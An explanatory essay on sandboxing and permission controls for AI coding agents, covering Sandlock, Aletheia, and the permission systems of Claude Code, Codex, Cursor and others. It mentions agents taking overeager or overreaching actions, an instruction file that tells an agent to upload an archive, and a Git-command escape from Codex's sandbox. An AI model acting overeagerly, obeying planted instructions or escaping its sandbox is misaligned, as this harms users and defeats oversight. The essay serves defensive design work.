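Nobody can list an agent's needs in advance, so a single policy for a whole session will be too broad for most steps or too narrow for some. Sandlock lets the policy change between steps and enforces each rule at the earliest point where it can be decided reliably. Landlock and seccomp enforce in the kernel the rules that are fixed before a command starts, such as which folders the command may write to or which system calls it may never make. If a decision depends on what the program does, such as which host it contacts, the kernel passes the decision to the supervisor. Sandlock blocks the action if neither the kernel nor the supervisor can safely determine whether to allow it.

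Suppose an agent has to install a project's packages and then run its tests. It runs the installer under a policy that allows writing to the dependency folder and connecting to the package registry. Landlock enforces the folder limit. Since the network rule names a host, the supervisor checks each connection and refuses any that don't go to the registry. When the installer finishes, the agent runs the tests under a second policy that blocks network access and changes to the dependency folder. If a new package runs hostile code when the tests load it, that code can't send the project's source over the network.

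The installation step is still exposed, because a hostile install script could send out anything it can read if the registry accepts uploads, as OpenAI's package server did. The installer's policy should therefore block access to login keys and other secrets.

Sometimes a single script installs the packages and runs the tests. The program that controls Sandlock can then detect when the test runner starts and withdraw network access. But Wang and Zheng warn that recognizing a program by its name isn't a security boundary, since hostile code can rename the program. It is safer to install the packages and run the tests with separate commands.

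Stages can also pass data to each other through a pipe. One stage might be able to read a private file but not use the network, while the next can use the network but not open the file. Sandlock controls what each stage may do, but not what the first one puts into the pipe, so whoever sets up the stages has to decide whether the data is safe to pass on.

Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws, so Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers. They ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and refused the right actions. It passed them all, but ten checks are too few to find subtle gaps.

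### Writing rules and keeping them current

Separate policies for each step mean more rules to write. Wang and Zheng ran Python, make, Node.js and the test runner pytest in Sandlock without changes, but only after granting them access to their temporary folders. They leave a systematic test of other agent tools to future work. Writing rules for those tools would probably take much of the effort, because compilers and package managers keep caches and settings in many different places.

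Rules in different parts of a system can also conflict. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a policy check approves each command before a sandbox runs it. The design completes 48 of 54 harmless tasks, by the paper's corrected estimate. The paper attributes the remaining refusals to a mismatch between two lists, because the check allowed writing to the temporary area but the sandbox didn't. A developer would see an approved command fail for no obvious reason.

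Lists of allowed network destinations need upkeep too. According to *Cursor 2.5*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, an administrator's list replaces Cursor's default list instead of adding to it. An administrator who wants to add one company server must also copy in the defaults, or agents lose access to them.

Automated tests could take over some of this work. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a coding task needs the permissions that a project's instruction file requests. Like Loupe, it removes one thing at a time and checks whether the tests still pass. In the paper's example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the instruction file also tells it to upload an archive, which requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and contact the destination. The tool runs the task once with all three permissions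 and once without each. If the renamed function passes its tests without a permission, the tool reports that permission as unnecessary.

Shi and colleagues designed Aletheia to catch malicious instruction files. It flagged all 314 malicious files in their test set and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. That is practical for a file that rarely changes but far too slow to repeat before every command.

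A policy written with this method would apply only to the task tested, and it would depend on the quality of the tests. Because Aletheia removes permissions separately, it could also report two permissions as unnecessary when the task needs at least one of them. A final run that removes them together, like Loupe's, would catch this error.

### When coding agents ask for permission

The makers of coding agents have avoided most of this work by choosing a few broad rules that suit almost any project. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code by default reads files freely but asks before it changes one or runs most commands. Users can turn on a sandbox, where commands that stay within its limits run without approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex has a sandbox by default, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*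 announced automatic sandboxing on Macs, and by February 2026 Cursor had also built it for Linux and Windows. Zed, a code editor, sandboxes its agent's terminal by default.

| Agent | Where it can write without asking | Network access without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox off | Nowhere | Generally none |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Project folder | None by default |
| Codex | Usually the project folder | None by default |
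| Cursor | Project and temporary folders | Restricted |
| Zed | Project folder, except Git's own records | None |

Sandbox rules are fairly strict about writing files and using the network, but they can be loose about reading. Claude Code's sandbox allows reads by default, and Cursor's gives read-only access outside the project. Unless the user adds a rule, an agent may be able to read login keys it doesn't need. This access does little harm while the network is off, but it becomes dangerous when someone approves a connection.

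Cursor chose sandboxing partly because users' lists of approved commands were too broad. When users approved a shell, or even the file search command "find", they gave the agent more power than they intended. A sandbox limits what a command can do, regardless of its name.

Sandboxing also reduces interruptions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These are the companies' own figures, and fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean that agents finish more work or do less harm.

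Fewer prompts could still improve safety if people read the remaining ones more carefully. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. This may be a sensible use of attention, but interrupting after seeing a mistake can be too late to prevent a leak.

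Reading a permission prompt carefully may not help if the prompt doesn't explain enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A sandbox rule applies even if the user misjudges what a script will do.

Some products now have a second model review the requests. OpenAI (2026) uses a feature called Auto-review when its staff run Codex. Codex sends the planned action and recent context to another agent, which can approve low-risk actions and riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorized. Anthropic's similar auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. That may be better than a tired person would do, but a sandbox still has to limit the damage from the actions the reviewer misses.

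*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect, and that permissions chosen in advance may not fit later situations. Changing permissions at each step, as Sandlock does, could mean fewer approvals, but somebody still has to decide what each step needs.

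### How people end up with a wider policy

When a sandbox blocks useful work, the quickest fix is often to turn it off. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex has a setting that gives full access to the machine with no approval prompts, but users can instead add folders to the sandbox or save a set of permissions for reuse. These options are safer, but the user has to work out what went wrong, while full access works whatever the cause.

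Many people seem to choose the easier option of letting agents act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 80 involved users who had done so. Some sessions would otherwise have required hundreds of approvals. The reports can't show how common this choice is among all users, because they leave out people who had no problems.

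People also widen policies one exception at a time. OpenAI's rules for its own staff let some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that only display information about a code change. This reduces interruptions, but every exception has to be safe. Cohen and colleagues found a way out of Codex through a Git command that seemed just as harmless.

A tool that learns from past approvals could make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve requests because they are tired or have a deadline, not because they trust the agent. A policy built from those approvals would permanently allow actions that people approved out of momentary impatience.

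Users often complain about broken network connections. Docker's first fix for Copy Fail cut off many 32-bit programs from the network, and Docker then offered a looser profile that reopened the flaw. In the Cursor forum thread about network controls, a user reported that the sandbox had stopped agents from running commands on a remote server and connecting to databases. In another thread, *Deep dive on sandbox*, a user called the feature either impractical or too hard to understand. Cursor's staff replied that its basic rules were simple and that a new review mode should greatly reduce permission requests. These are individual complaints, but they suggest that when a sandbox blocks an action, it should show which rule was responsible.

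Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents before building SideKernel. Of these, 26 (38%) were using a separate sandbox, 7 (10%) had stopped and 35 (51%) had never used one. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 who had used a sandbox, the most common complaints were about setting everything up again, getting network connections to work and sharing files with the host.

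Only a minority of the non-users were put off by inconvenience, though. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Another 7 thought their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so the survey probably undercounts people with some protection. On the other hand, a third of the respondents worked in security, and Prasakis expects sandboxes to be less popular among developers in general. The sample was also small and informal, and came partly from Prasakis's own contacts.

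Prasakis then turned the main complaints into 23 tests, each checking whether a sandbox had a particular feature, and applied them to five products. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12. Prasakis built SideKernel and also designed the tests, which could have favored it. The tests also don't measure whether developers finish more work or keep their sandboxes switched on.

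SideKernel gains some convenience by relaxing the deny-by-default rule. It automatically shares the current folder with the agent, which can then edit or destroy anything in it. It also makes any port opened in the sandbox available on the host, so a malicious agent could offer a harmful service there. Its only network control allows either all traffic or only connections to Claude's service. A developer who wants to install one package therefore has to allow all traffic, whereas Docker Sandboxes can allow just the package registry.

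Anthropic also loosened the design of its Cowork product after it caused practical problems. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so it was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program to the host, but the code the agent writes still runs in the virtual machine. The company says this had little effect on security, which is plausible because the virtual machine still controls that code's access to files and the network. Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because updates to the virtual machine kept breaking them. Those servers now run outside the sandbox like any other installed software, and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

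Protection can also disappear without anyone choosing to remove it. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agent sandboxes inside containers run commands unprotected, without warning, when the kernel lacks a feature they need. Sandlock avoids this by refusing to start on kernels that are too old. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues tested that their sandbox blocked what it should and allowed what the policy permitted. In everyday use, the second test could catch a policy that is too strict before a frustrated developer turns it off.
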